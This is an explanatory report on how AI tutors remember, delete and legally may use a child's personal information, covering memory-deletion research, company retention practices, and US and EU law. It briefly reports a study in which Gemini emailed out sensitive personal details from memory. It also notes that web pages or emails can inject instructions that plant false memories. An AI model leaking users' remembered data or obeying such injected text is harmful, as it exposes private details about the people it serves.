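She tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models. In one test, 100 invented people each told the assistant ten facts, then asked it to delete one. Before deletion, DeLLM and an ordinary assistant with memory both correctly answered all the questions about the facts to be deleted. Afterwards, DeLLM answered 2.5% of those questions correctly, close to the 1% to 1.7% that the models managed by guessing without memory. The ordinary assistant, which had only been asked to forget, still answered 96% or more. DeLLM also answered all the questions about the facts it was supposed to keep.

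A second test used longer facts about fictitious authors. When the ordinary assistant with GPT-5 nano was asked to forget these facts, its score on questions about them rose from 89% to 95%, probably because each request repeated the fact. DeLLM's score fell from 92.5% to 37.5%, close to the 35% achieved by guessing. Such a high score for guessing suggests that the questions revealed a lot about their answers.

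Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message whose embedding was similar to the unwanted fact. With a loose setting, this cut correct answers about the deleted facts to 9%, but accuracy on the facts it should have kept also fell, from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate meant deleting so much that accuracy on those facts fell to 25.8%.

Giving the model fewer messages can make its answers less accurate. On a set of human conversations, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with GPT-4.1 nano and 69% with GPT-5 nano, compared with 84% and 76% when the models could read every message. For the longer facts about authors, DeLLM did better than the full history with both models.

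The method has gaps that matter for a tutor. It tracks only what the model wrote, so if Maya later says "I'm at Dad's new flat this week", the software has no link from that message to the first one. It also deletes whole messages, so if she mentioned the divorce and that she likes diagrams in the same message, it would delete both. A company can't apply it properly to old conversations, because nobody recorded which messages were in the context. The definition also allows a company to mark a message as unavailable to the model instead of erasing it. That would stop the tutor from bringing up the divorce, but anyone who can read the database could still see the remark.

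### How long companies keep deleted data

When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to the company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. De-identifying means removing names and other identifying details, which is difficult to do well with a child's conversation. "My parents are divorcing and I'm in Ms Lopez's algebra class" could identify Maya to anyone at her school.

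Other copies are deleted on different schedules. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. It may also keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a file that the user saved separately from it. OpenAI says that backups of files in business and education workspaces may last up to 30 more days.

In 2025, Gemini's privacy notice said that Google kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them, because it stored them separately from the user's account.

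A court can override a company's deletion rules. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as part of a copyright suit by The New York Times. The order covered consumer accounts, including chats that users had chosen to delete, but not ChatGPT's enterprise and education versions. It stopped applying to new chats in late September 2025. OpenAI said at the time that its usual 30-day limit had always excluded data it was legally required to retain. So a company can sincerely promise a family that it will delete Maya's remark within a month and then be legally barred from doing so.

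Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news publishers in the same case asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs they wanted as evidence. A Ukrainian report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), says that OpenAI had agreed to hand over a sample of 20 million chats. The publishers also allege that OpenAI had built an internal database of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the suit began. If so, the exception for de-identified chats covers a lot of material.

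### Who else can reach the record

Someone in Maya's own home is the person most likely to see what the tutor remembers about her. If her brother uses the family tablet while she is logged in, he can simply ask it. Deleting chats before handing over the tablet would not reliably prevent this, because the assistants in FORGETMENOT could still recall a lot after chats were deleted.

Staff and contractors may also read conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action, filed in September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that people at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. No court has ruled on these allegations.

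Connected tools can send information out of the account. Jarin and colleagues let Gemini send emails and gave it requests that called for personal details missing from the current conversation. In 31.9% of attempts, the email Gemini sent contained the true detail, which could only have come from memory. The emails revealed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage. The requests were designed to draw these details out, so the result shows that such leaks are possible but not how often they would happen in normal use. The other four assistants would not send emails on their own.

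OpenAI says that disconnecting an app stops future access to its data but leaves any chats that already used that data. A web page, document or email that the assistant reads may also contain instructions that cause it to store a false memory.

Finally, an intruder can take everybody's records at once. PowerSchool sells software that many North American schools use to keep student records. In December 2024, someone used a stolen login to enter its customer support portal and copied data from school districts across the United States and Canada. Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts later charged a 19-year-old student and said the ransom demand included a threat to publish the data of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, including names, addresses, Social Security numbers and medical information. The student pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to four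 years in prison.

PowerSchool paid a ransom in return for an assurance that the thief had deleted the data. In May 2025, the company acknowledged that someone was trying to extort school districts using data samples that matched the stolen records.

These were conventional school records, with no AI tutor involved. A tutor's memory would add what each child got wrong, said about home and seemed to feel. The breach also shows that keeping records after they are no longer useful exposes more people. The Toronto District School Board told families that the stolen data included records of students who had enrolled as far back as 1985.

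## What may US services keep about children and students, and for how long?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the limits on what an AI tutor may store depend on the student's age, who supplies the tutor and which state the student lives in. A company that offers a commercial app to 12-year-olds must publish a timeframe for deleting what they tell it, but if the Toronto school board were in the United States, no federal privacy law would have required it to delete its records from 1985.

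Two federal laws matter most. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children under 13 who use commercial online services. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers student records at schools and colleges that receive federal education money.

### Children under 13

Congress passed COPPA in 1998 and left the details to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC's current rule appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*. The rule applies to commercial services directed to children under 13, and to others whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from a child. It exempts many non-profit organisations, possibly including Khan Academy.

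Personal information includes names, email addresses, photographs and voice recordings. For a tutor, the most important category is information about the child or the child's parents that the service collects from the child online and combines with an identifier. If Maya's account includes her name or email address, this category covers her sign error, her liking for diagrams, her diagnosis and her parents' divorce.

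It is less certain whether the definition covers derived records, such as an inference that Maya has "low motivation". Industry groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that inferred data falls outside it. The agency's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which explains the latest amendments, excludes only inferences drawn from sources other than the child. An inference from Maya's own messages therefore probably counts, but the agency did not say so explicitly.

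Before collecting any of this, the operator must notify a parent and obtain verifiable parental consent, which means taking reasonable steps to confirm that the person agreeing is the child's parent. The parent might use a payment card, speak to trained staff by video, or submit photo identification for comparison with a picture of their face. Parents can later review the information, so Maya's parents could read what she told the tutor about their divorce. Parents can also have the information deleted and forbid further use, although the operator may then close the child's account.

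### How long is "reasonably necessary"?

Since 22 April 2026, operators have had to follow a stricter retention clause. They may keep a child's personal information "for only as long as is reasonably necessary" to serve the specific purposes they collected it for, and never indefinitely. They also need a written policy that states why they collect the information, what business need they have to keep it and when they will delete it.

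In *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, Newby, Razmazma and colleagues advise companies to put this policy in the privacy notice itself, not behind a link. They also warn that "for as long as necessary" is not an acceptable timeframe. But they expect companies can describe information in broad categories, such as "education information". Maya's tutor could then set the same deletion date for records of her sign error and her parents' divorce.

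The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Dupree (2026), in *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now In Full Effect*. State attorneys general can also enforce the law (Bloomberg Government, *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids' Privacy Update*, 2026).

The clause is hard to apply to a tutor because teaching a child mathematics can take ten years. Companies asked what "reasonably necessary" means in a neighbouring clause on how much a service may collect, and the Federal Trade Commission said only that the standard is "inherently fact-specific". The Commission does let an operator keep data for a set period after a child last uses the service, if the operator has a business need and explains this in its policy. A tutor's policy might be to delete everything 12 months after the last session. If Maya started at 8 and came back every school year, the company would still have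 her earliest messages when she turned 13.

Whether that is lawful probably depends on the item. The tutor needs an estimate of Maya's skill at one-step equations while she is building on that skill, and her preference for diagrams for as long as she uses the tutor. An error that she stopped making two years ago is much less useful. The reason she missed a week of practice soon becomes irrelevant. The tutor can keep setting shorter exercises without storing the diagnosis that led her to ask for them.

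In a 2022 policy statement on education technology, which remains part of its guidance, the FTC called it unreasonable to keep children's data for speculative future uses. A company would therefore have a poor legal argument for keeping everything in case it turns out to matter. The technical argument is good, because software can't identify in advance which part of a history will be relevant to a later question.

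The duty to delete also applies when no parent has asked for deletion. The FTC issued a reminder of this in May 2018, according to the law firm Hunton. The agency's example was a parent who decides not to renew a child's subscription (National Law Review, *FTC Provides Insight into COPPA Deletion Requirements*).

### What the FTC has punished

Several FTC cases mark the outer limits of retention under COPPA:

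- **Kurbo (2022).** This weight-management app for children kept their information for three years, whether or not the account was active, unless a parent asked for deletion.
- **Edmodo (2023).** The FTC alleged that this classroom platform kept students' information indefinitely, used it for advertising and left schools to handle parental consent. Under the settlement, Edmodo had to be able to justify any retention period as reasonably necessary.
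- **Amazon (2023).** The FTC accused the company of indefinitely keeping personal information that it had collected from children, including voice recordings from its Alexa assistant.
- **Microsoft (2023).** According to the FTC, the company kept information about children who had started to create an account but never finished.

All four companies settled, so no court decided what retention period is too long. The cases also involved data kept with no time limit or for periods that had little to do with its use, so they give little guidance on a tutor that keeps an active student's errors for four years.

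The FTC can also act outside COPPA, under the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which protects people of any age. In December 2025 it proposed a settlement with Illuminate Education, a school software company whose data breach had exposed information about some 10 million students. The complaint, brought under that ban, concerned poor security and misleading promises, but the proposed order also required the company to delete data it didn't need and to publish a retention schedule.

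### Training AI on a child's messages

The amended rule requires separate parental consent before an operator discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the FTC has not defined "integral". However, the FTC has stated that disclosing information to train or develop AI does not qualify.

Many tutors send each message to another company's language model. If that company uses the message only to generate the reply, it is probably supporting the tutor's internal operations, which the rule does not treat as disclosure. If it also trains its own models on Maya's messages, the tutoring company needs her parent's separate consent and can't deny her access if the parent refuses.

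This requirement does not cover a company that trains its own model on its own users' chats. The company must disclose the purpose and set a deletion date, but the parent's general consent appears to be enough. A parent can forbid further use but risks losing the account.

### When a tutor's memory becomes a school record

FERPA, passed in 1974, protects education records, which are records that directly relate to a student and that a school, or a party acting for it, maintains. Notes about Maya's algebra clearly relate to her, but it is harder to say whether anyone "maintains" them in this sense.

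In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that marks students gave each other's work in class were not education records under FERPA at that stage. It suggested that maintaining a record means something like keeping it in a filing cabinet or a permanent database. By that reasoning, a chat that disappears at the end of a session might not be an education record. A memory entry that a vendor stores for months on the school's behalf very probably is, so adding persistent memory to a school's chatbot can bring the stored entries under FERPA.

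A school normally needs a parent's written consent to disclose these records. Most vendors avoid this requirement because the regulations let a school treat an outside company as a "school official" under these conditions:

- The company performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
- The school directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records.
- The company uses the records only for the purpose of the disclosure and does not pass them on without permission.

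The company must also have a legitimate educational interest in the records, and the school must explain in a yearly notice who counts as a school official. The school doesn't have to ask Maya's parents for permission or tell them about each vendor.

Parents can inspect their child's records, and the school has up to 45 days to comply with a request. They can also ask the school to amend anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can request a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement to the file. These rights pass to the student at 18, or earlier if the student enters college.

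This procedure suits a paper file better than a tutor's memory. Maya would have about 19 more sessions in 45 days, and the software might rewrite an entry such as "struggles with fractions" several times before her parents saw it. Parents also can't use the amendment process to dispute a teacher's judgement, such as a grade, and a school might argue that a mastery estimate is the same kind of judgement.

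FERPA sets no general limit on retention because Congress wrote it to control who can see records. Schools have good reasons to keep some records for decades, since former students need transcripts. The regulations forbid a school to destroy a record while a parent's request to inspect it is pending, and they require destruction only in particular cases, such as when an outside organisation finishes a study using the school's data. The deletion date for an AI tutor's memory usually comes from the contract, state law or, if the student is under 13, COPPA.

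Families can't sue a school for breaking FERPA, as the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). They can complain to the US Department of Education, whose most severe penalty is withdrawing federal funds.

### When a school consents for the parents

COPPA requires a parent's consent, but FTC guidance lets a school consent in the parents' place if the company uses the information only for the school's educational purposes and not for its own commercial ones. The school then receives the COPPA notice and can ask the company to show or delete a child's data.

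In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission proposed adding this arrangement to the rule, along with definitions of a school and a permitted educational purpose. It left the proposal out of the 2025 amendments because the Department of Education was planning to revise the FERPA regulations and the two sets of rules might have conflicted. As of August 2026, the rule still listed no school exception to parental consent.

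Schools and vendors therefore have to rely on guidance. The FTC recommends, but does not require, that the school or district make the decision instead of an individual teacher. The guidance also leaves it unclear when improving a tutor for the school that uses it becomes developing a product to sell elsewhere.

### What states add

California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 2016, covers online services designed and marketed for schools. It bars them from selling students' information, using it for targeted advertising, or building profiles of students except for school purposes. The law allows a learner model that serves Maya's lessons, but the company must delete her information if the school asks. Another California law requires the vendor to certify in its contract that it will not keep students' records after the contract ends.

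New York's Education Law section 2-d, passed in 2014, bars vendors from selling student data or using it for marketing. Each contract must specify what happens to the data when the contract expires, and the school must publish this information.

Neither state sets a fixed number of years for these vendors. Both link deletion to the relationship with the school, so a vendor could keep Maya's history for as long as her district renews the contract. The rules also don't cover a general-purpose app she finds on her own.

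### Maya in three settings

The table compares a commercial tutor that Maya's school supplies with a consumer app that she uses at 12 and at 13. In this example, the app's maker knows her age. The table leaves out state law.

| | School's tutor, age 12 | Consumer app, age 12 | Same app, age 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal privacy law | FERPA and COPPA | COPPA | Neither |
| Who agrees to collection | Usually the school | A parent | Maya, by accepting the terms |
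| Can parents see the record? | Yes, through the school | Yes, from the company | Only if the company allows it |
| Who can require deletion? | The school | A parent | Nobody |
| Deletion deadline | COPPA policy and school contract | COPPA policy | Whatever the company promises |
| Third party trains AI on her messages | Outside the school's authority to consent | Separate parental consent | No specific rule |

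She loses the most protection on her thirteenth birthday. COPPA's retention clause applies to information collected from a child. If her birthday falls halfway through the school year, then on a natural reading the clause still covers her first 60 sessions but not the next 60. It is unclear whether it covers an entry that merges sign errors from both halves of the year. New sessions with the school's tutor would also lose COPPA's protection that day, but FERPA and the contract would still apply.

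Maya can also lose COPPA's protection at 12 by giving a false age. A general-purpose app has COPPA duties only if its operator actually knows she is a child. It is unsettled whether a company "knows" something a child has told only its chatbot, but a stored entry reading "Maya is 12" would make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know. In February 2026, the FTC announced that it would not penalise general-audience and mixed-audience services for collecting children's data without parental consent solely to verify age, if they meet certain conditions. Services aimed primarily at children must treat every user as a child anyway.

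At 13, Maya has protections that depend heavily on where she lives. In New York, the Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, covers minors up to 17. A service that knows her age or is aimed mainly at minors must get her informed consent for any use of her data not strictly necessary for a permitted purpose, such as providing what she asked for. In California, larger companies must delete information she gave them if she asks, subject to exceptions, and can't sell it unless she agrees. Some states also regulate chatbots used by minors. Elsewhere she may have little protection beyond the company's own promises, which the FTC can enforce if they are deceptive.

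Congress has considered extending federal protection to teenagers but had not done so by August 2026, and the FTC's rule still defined a child as someone under 13. On 29 June 2026 the House passed a bill on privacy and safety for children and teens (Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*) by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The House version left out a duty of care that senators considered essential. In early August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, setting up a clash with the House (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

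### Too vague, or already too strict?

Critics call these laws, and FERPA in particular, vague and easy to bypass. FERPA's protection depends largely on a contract between the school and the company, and many teachers use tools without one. Kelso, Soneji and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions*, surveyed 375 US educators who used apps that their institutions had not provided. The educators named 494 different apps. Fifty-five listed ChatGPT, including 31 who taught below college level, although its terms bar children under 13. Only 24 educators mentioned security or privacy as a reason for choosing an app.

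Kelso and colleagues also read the privacy policies of 14 popular apps. Eight claimed to comply with FERPA. Five others, including Khan Academy, claimed this only when an institution had bought a licence, so a teacher who signs a class up for free accounts may lose that assurance without noticing. Old data also tends to remain after educators stop using an app. Of 94 educators who had stopped using at least one, 13 knew that it offered a way to delete the data and nine used it.

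The survey recruited only people who already used unapproved tools, so it can't show how common this is. Some answers were also doubtful, as two teachers apparently reported still using Edmodo in late 2024, two years after it had closed. The survey did not include students, who can bypass a school even more easily. If Maya pastes her homework into a chatbot on her own phone, the school has no record to protect and FERPA does not apply.

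Services can also avoid the limits by de-identifying chats, since both laws protect only identifiable information, but software does this unreliably. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 mathematics sessions that a tutoring platform had already processed with Presidio, a widely used de-identification tool. Presidio had missed 159 names, often because students typed casually, as in "hey olivia". About 65% of the messages it had redacted contained at least one mistaken redaction, because it mistook numbers in calculations for identifiers such as driving licence numbers. Language models given instructions about mathematics did much better but still made errors, so a company that keeps de-identified chats after its deletion date may still be keeping some children's names.

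Those who fear overregulation say the rules already cost too much. kidSAFE, which runs an approved compliance programme, warned the Federal Trade Commission that the new security requirements could ruin small companies or lead them to ignore the children who use their services. The agency replied that kidSAFE had offered no evidence. The agency estimated that writing a retention policy would take about ten hours. An advertising trade group called this too low but gave no evidence.

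A better objection, at least for tutors, is that families expect some services to remember. kidSAFE argued that deleting children's data on a schedule would be unfair when parents have paid for a lifetime subscription. If a tutor erased Maya's learner model every June, she would have to repeat work each September. The FTC refused to allow indefinite retention even for lifetime subscriptions, but a company can choose a retention period that covers the summer.

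One argument for leaving the period vague comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which told the FTC that a fixed maximum would encourage companies to keep data for the full time allowed. This is plausible, and a single limit would suit neither a mastery estimate nor a remark about a divorce. But without a fixed limit, the company that benefits from keeping Maya's data is the first to decide how long is reasonable, and often nobody outside the company will review that decision.

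## May a chatbot use what a minor told it in an earlier session?

From 1 January 2027, New York will often bar chatbots from using what a minor told them in an earlier session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026 that restricts what a chatbot may do with health information and other personal matters that a user under 18 mentioned in an earlier session. COPPA and FERPA mainly control who may collect, keep and see a child's information, whereas the New York law limits what a chatbot does with it, even if the company collected it lawfully.

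The signed measure, bill S9051B in the state Senate and A10379C in the Assembly, lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026). Most concern how a chatbot talks, such as claiming to be human, flattering the user or encouraging self-harm, but one concerns memory.

Despite its title, the law covers any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", not just companion apps. This includes ChatGPT and any tutor built on a language model, whether a company or a non-profit runs it. The law probably doesn't cover software that only sets exercises and updates mastery estimates.

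### The wording of the clause

The memory clause bars a chatbot from using information if both of these are true:

- It concerns the user's health or well-being, whether mental or physical, or other "matters personal to the user".
- The chatbot acquired it from the user "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session".

A chatbot must not use a remark once either time limit has passed. If Maya lives in New York and ends a session at 4.30, the chatbot can't use a remark from that session in a new one she opens at 4.40. The twelve-hour limit matters when she returns to the same conversation. Many chat applications let users reopen an old conversation, and the application resends the earlier messages to the model. If Maya continues Tuesday's chat on Thursday, the application may break the rule even if it has no memory feature.

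At the signing, Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). But the clause restricts use, not storage, so a company could keep Maya's remark about the divorce in its database for as long as other laws allow. Staff could still read it, and an intruder could still steal it.

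The law does not define "use" either. A ban on use could mean only that the tutor must not bring up the divorce, or more broadly that the divorce must not influence its replies at all. A company would struggle to prove that it had met the broader standard if the remark was in the context window, so it is safest to leave the remark out.

The words "from the user" leave another gap. If Maya's teacher tells the tutor about her diagnosis, the tutor has not acquired the information from Maya, and the clause doesn't seem to apply. A company might make the same argument about derived records, claiming that its software worked out "anxious about tests" by itself. That argument is weaker, because it would let a company escape the clause by paraphrasing what a child said.

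The clause has no exception for consent. Neither Maya nor her parents can consent to the tutor remembering her diagnosis, although COPPA lets a company collect the same information with a parent's consent. The law also voids any contract term that waives liability. Maya can still repeat the information in a new session, and the tutor can use it for the rest of that session, up to twelve hours. A student who needs an adjustment because of a diagnosis may therefore have to mention it more often.

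The vaguest phrase is "matters personal to the user", which is not among the fourteen terms the law defines. Read alone, it could mean anything about a particular person. But courts often interpret a general phrase by the specific words next to it, which here are about health and well-being. That would limit the phrase to private matters such as family trouble. The state attorney general can issue rules to carry out the law, and it would be useful for those rules to define the phrase.

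### Unchecked ages and penalties

A company may offer the restricted features only if it has used an approved method to check the user's age and doesn't know that the user is a minor. The ban therefore covers adults whose age the company hasn't checked, as Gioino (2026) also reports in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*. If an adult in New York tells an assistant about her diabetes and asks for recipes a week later, the assistant may not take the diabetes into account until the company has established that she is an adult.

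Companies can take a user's word that they are a minor, but they can't rely on a ticked box marked "I am over 18" to establish that a user is an adult. They must offer more than one way to check a user's age, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the age data immediately afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it.

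Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The office can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, restitution, any profits from the violation and a court order to stop. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by user, session or message. If Maya mentioned her diagnosis in her first session and the tutor used it in each of her other 119 sessions that year, counting by session would put the maximum penalty for one child at nearly $3 million.

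A court can also order a company to destroy "unlawfully obtained data" and any algorithm trained on it. It's doubtful whether this remedy covers breaches of the memory clause, because a company can obtain a remark lawfully and break the law only by using it later.

### Would a mathematics tutor be exempt?

The law exempts some systems that companies offer solely for one purpose. The most relevant exemption covers "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", if the system "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".

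A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini clearly doesn't qualify, because it responds on almost any topic. Adding a study mode probably wouldn't change that if the student could switch it off or change the subject.

A mathematics-only tutor has a better case but faces two difficulties. First, teaching a child algebra is not obviously "research or technical assistance". Second, the bill's history suggests that legislators did not intend to exempt tutors in general. In its opposition memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council complained that an earlier draft had no exemption for education. The final text lacks two provisions the Council also opposed, a ban on first-person pronouns and a right for individuals to sue, but it still has no education exemption.

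The other difficulty is the word "unable". Developers usually keep a language model on one subject by giving it instructions, which a persistent user can often get around. A tutor has already responded on another topic if it sympathises when Maya mentions the divorce, or if it directs a distressed child to a helpline, as any responsible company would want it to.

If a tutor did qualify, it would be exempt from all twelve prohibitions. The law would then not stop it from using Maya's diagnosis from an earlier session or from flattering her. A company that relied on this exemption would take a considerable risk, at least until the attorney general or a court explains what it covers.

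### Maya's five items

The table shows whether Maya's tutor, if it is not exempt, could probably use each item in a later session. Her request for shorter exercises and her diagnosis have separate rows because the answers may differ.

| Item | Usable in a later session? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sign error | Yes | Fairly high |
| One-step equations mastered | Yes | Fairly high |
| Prefers diagrams | Probably | Moderate |
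| ADHD diagnosis | No | High |
| Request for shorter exercises | Unclear | Low |
| Parents' divorce | No | High |

The sign error and the mastered skill are facts about schoolwork, and it would be odd to group them with health and well-being as "matters personal". If the phrase did cover them, the law would bar a tutor from adjusting its lessons to earlier answers. But the text doesn't clearly rule out that reading, and wrong answers do come "from the user".

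A preference for diagrams is also ordinary information about learning. The risk is higher if Maya says diagrams help because of her ADHD, since the entry would then concern her health.

Shorter exercises are the hardest case. Under COPPA, the tutor can drop Maya's diagnosis and keep the setting for shorter exercises. In New York, the attorney general could argue that a setting based on the diagnosis still uses the diagnosis. The company would be safer if Maya had asked for shorter exercises without giving a reason, or if her parent or teacher had chosen the setting.

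The divorce is almost certainly a personal matter and may also concern her well-being. But the tutor can still tell from the application's own log that she did no practice that week.

How the software words an entry could also matter. An entry such as "4 of 10 right on adding fractions, 12 March" records schoolwork, but "Feels hopeless about fractions", even if it came from the same session, describes a child's state of mind and probably concerns her well-being.

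### Arguments over the law

Supporters mainly worry that children will become emotionally dependent on chatbots. The fact sheet *Advanced AI Chatbots* from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that helped develop the bill, lists data retention among the ways a chatbot can simulate companionship. It describes students who start with schoolwork, move on to personal topics and come to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. A tutor could strengthen that impression by asking Maya how things were at home a week after she mentioned the divorce.

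Many young people confide in chatbots. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In a Common Sense Media survey, 52% of those aged 13 to 17 used AI companions at least a few times a month. These figures do not show that memory makes anyone more dependent, which would require comparing similar chatbots with and without it.

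The Business Council called the twelve-hour limit arbitrary and warned that it would impair accessibility features and saved preferences. It also argued that students from poorer families, who use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose most if companies withdrew or restricted their products. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill. It argued that companies can't tell in advance what counts as a personal matter, and that the restrictions would "effectively eliminate AI tutoring with adaptive personalization".

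That last claim is exaggerated when applied to memory. A tutor can adapt to a student using mastery estimates and a list of the student's errors, and the clause probably allows both. No study cited here found that remembering a child's private life improved learning.

The argument about poorer students is stronger, because it depends on how companies react. To comply, a company has to separate personal matters from schoolwork, and software does this unreliably, as GPT-4o's labels for ChatGPT's memory entries showed. A cautious company facing fines of $25,000 might switch off all memory for minors, and Maya's tutor would then forget both the divorce and the minus sign. Families that can afford a human tutor would still have one who remembers both. The opponents did not estimate how many companies would switch off memory.

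People outside the industry also worry that the law is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection non-profit, told LaCasse it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A rule that excluded academic results and learning preferences from "matters personal" would remove most of the problem for tutors, but it would not help with other parts of the law, which may affect them more. The law bars a chatbot from implying that it has a professional relationship with a minor, which an AI that calls itself "your tutor" arguably does. The Business Council thought the ban on personal opinions could cover "I think you did a great job on that answer".

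CCIA also wanted the law to protect only children under 13, as COPPA does. That limit would exclude most of the teenagers supporters had in mind, including Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 after talking to ChatGPT. His parents campaigned for the law.

The clause could also work against its own purpose because it has no exception for safety. If a student mentions self-harm on Monday and sounds desperate on Wednesday, a strict reading would stop the chatbot from using Monday's remark to judge how serious the danger is.

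### Other states, Congress and the courts

California took a different approach in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law requires chatbot operators to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Gluck told LaCasse that the law also requires stronger parental controls. Neither article mentions a limit on what a chatbot may remember.

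*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had passed by 1 September. It predates SB 1119 and the new New York law, but includes an earlier law from each of those two states. Ten of the twelve add duties when the user is a minor, which generally include giving parents tools to manage privacy settings and screen time. Such tools might let a parent turn memory off, but that is much weaker than New York's ban, which applies whatever the parent chooses.

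Memory can also affect whether these laws apply. Most of them cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship across several interactions. A homework helper that starts afresh each session might fall outside such a law, and adding persistent memory could bring it under the law. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader laws that cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for some business and other narrow uses.

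ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Donald Trump had warned states not to regulate it. A federal law that overrode state AI rules could remove New York's memory clause without replacing it.

Courts could also narrow the law. On 13 November the technology trade group NetChoice sued New York over a different measure, S4505, which requires websites to display warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). NetChoice argues that the state is forcing companies to speak. A similar free-speech argument would apply better to the chatbot law's limits on flattery and opinions than to its memory clause, which restricts the use of data. If a court struck down those limits, the memory clause could survive, because the law says that if a court invalidates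 one part, the rest stays in force.

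## What do data protection rules outside the United States require?

If Maya lived in the European Union, one law, the GDPR, would govern what information a tutor could collect about her, what it could use the information for and how long it could keep it. The GDPR would still protect her after her thirteenth birthday. It has applied since May 2018 to companies, charities and schools, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

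The GDPR covers a tutor's conclusions about Maya as well as her own words. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant asked to see his marked exam script. The EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. By the same reasoning, the law covers Maya's "−2x − 6" and the tutor's note that she loses the sign.

### What a tutor may store under the GDPR

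An organisation needs one of six lawful bases to use personal data. A state school would usually rely on its public task of teaching. A company that sells an app to families might rely on consent, on a contract, or on its legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against the child's interests.

When a school supplies the tutor, the school is normally the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. The company is then a processor, which must follow the school's instructions and delete or return the data when the service ends.

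*Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the GDPR's official text, requires the controller to have a specific purpose and use only the data necessary for it. The controller must keep the data accurate and can't store it in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. It must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, which is difficult for a company that can't explain why it needs a certain kind of entry.

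If the purpose is to teach Maya algebra, a company can easily justify storing her sign error, but not the divorce. The case for keeping full transcripts is less clear. Searching the original messages worked better than any summary in some benchmarks, but that doesn't establish that a tutor needs a child's exact words to teach her.

The GDPR also requires data protection by default. Unless someone changes the settings, a service may use only the data necessary for each purpose. This limits how much data the service collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. A tutor could probably record Maya's errors by default, but a general record of her life outside lessons would need a deliberate choice by someone entitled to make it.

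### Age and consent

When an online service relies on a child's own consent, the GDPR sets the minimum age at 16 but lets each country lower it. Eduverse's *Children's consent*, which reproduces Article 8, lists 13 as the lowest age a country can set. Sweden chose 13, Austria and Italy 14, and France 15, while Germany and Ireland kept 16. Below the national age, a parent must give or authorise consent, and the service must make reasonable efforts to verify that a parent has done so.

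A 12-year-old needs a parent's consent in every EU country. A 13-year-old can consent without a parent in Sweden but must wait until 16 in Ireland.

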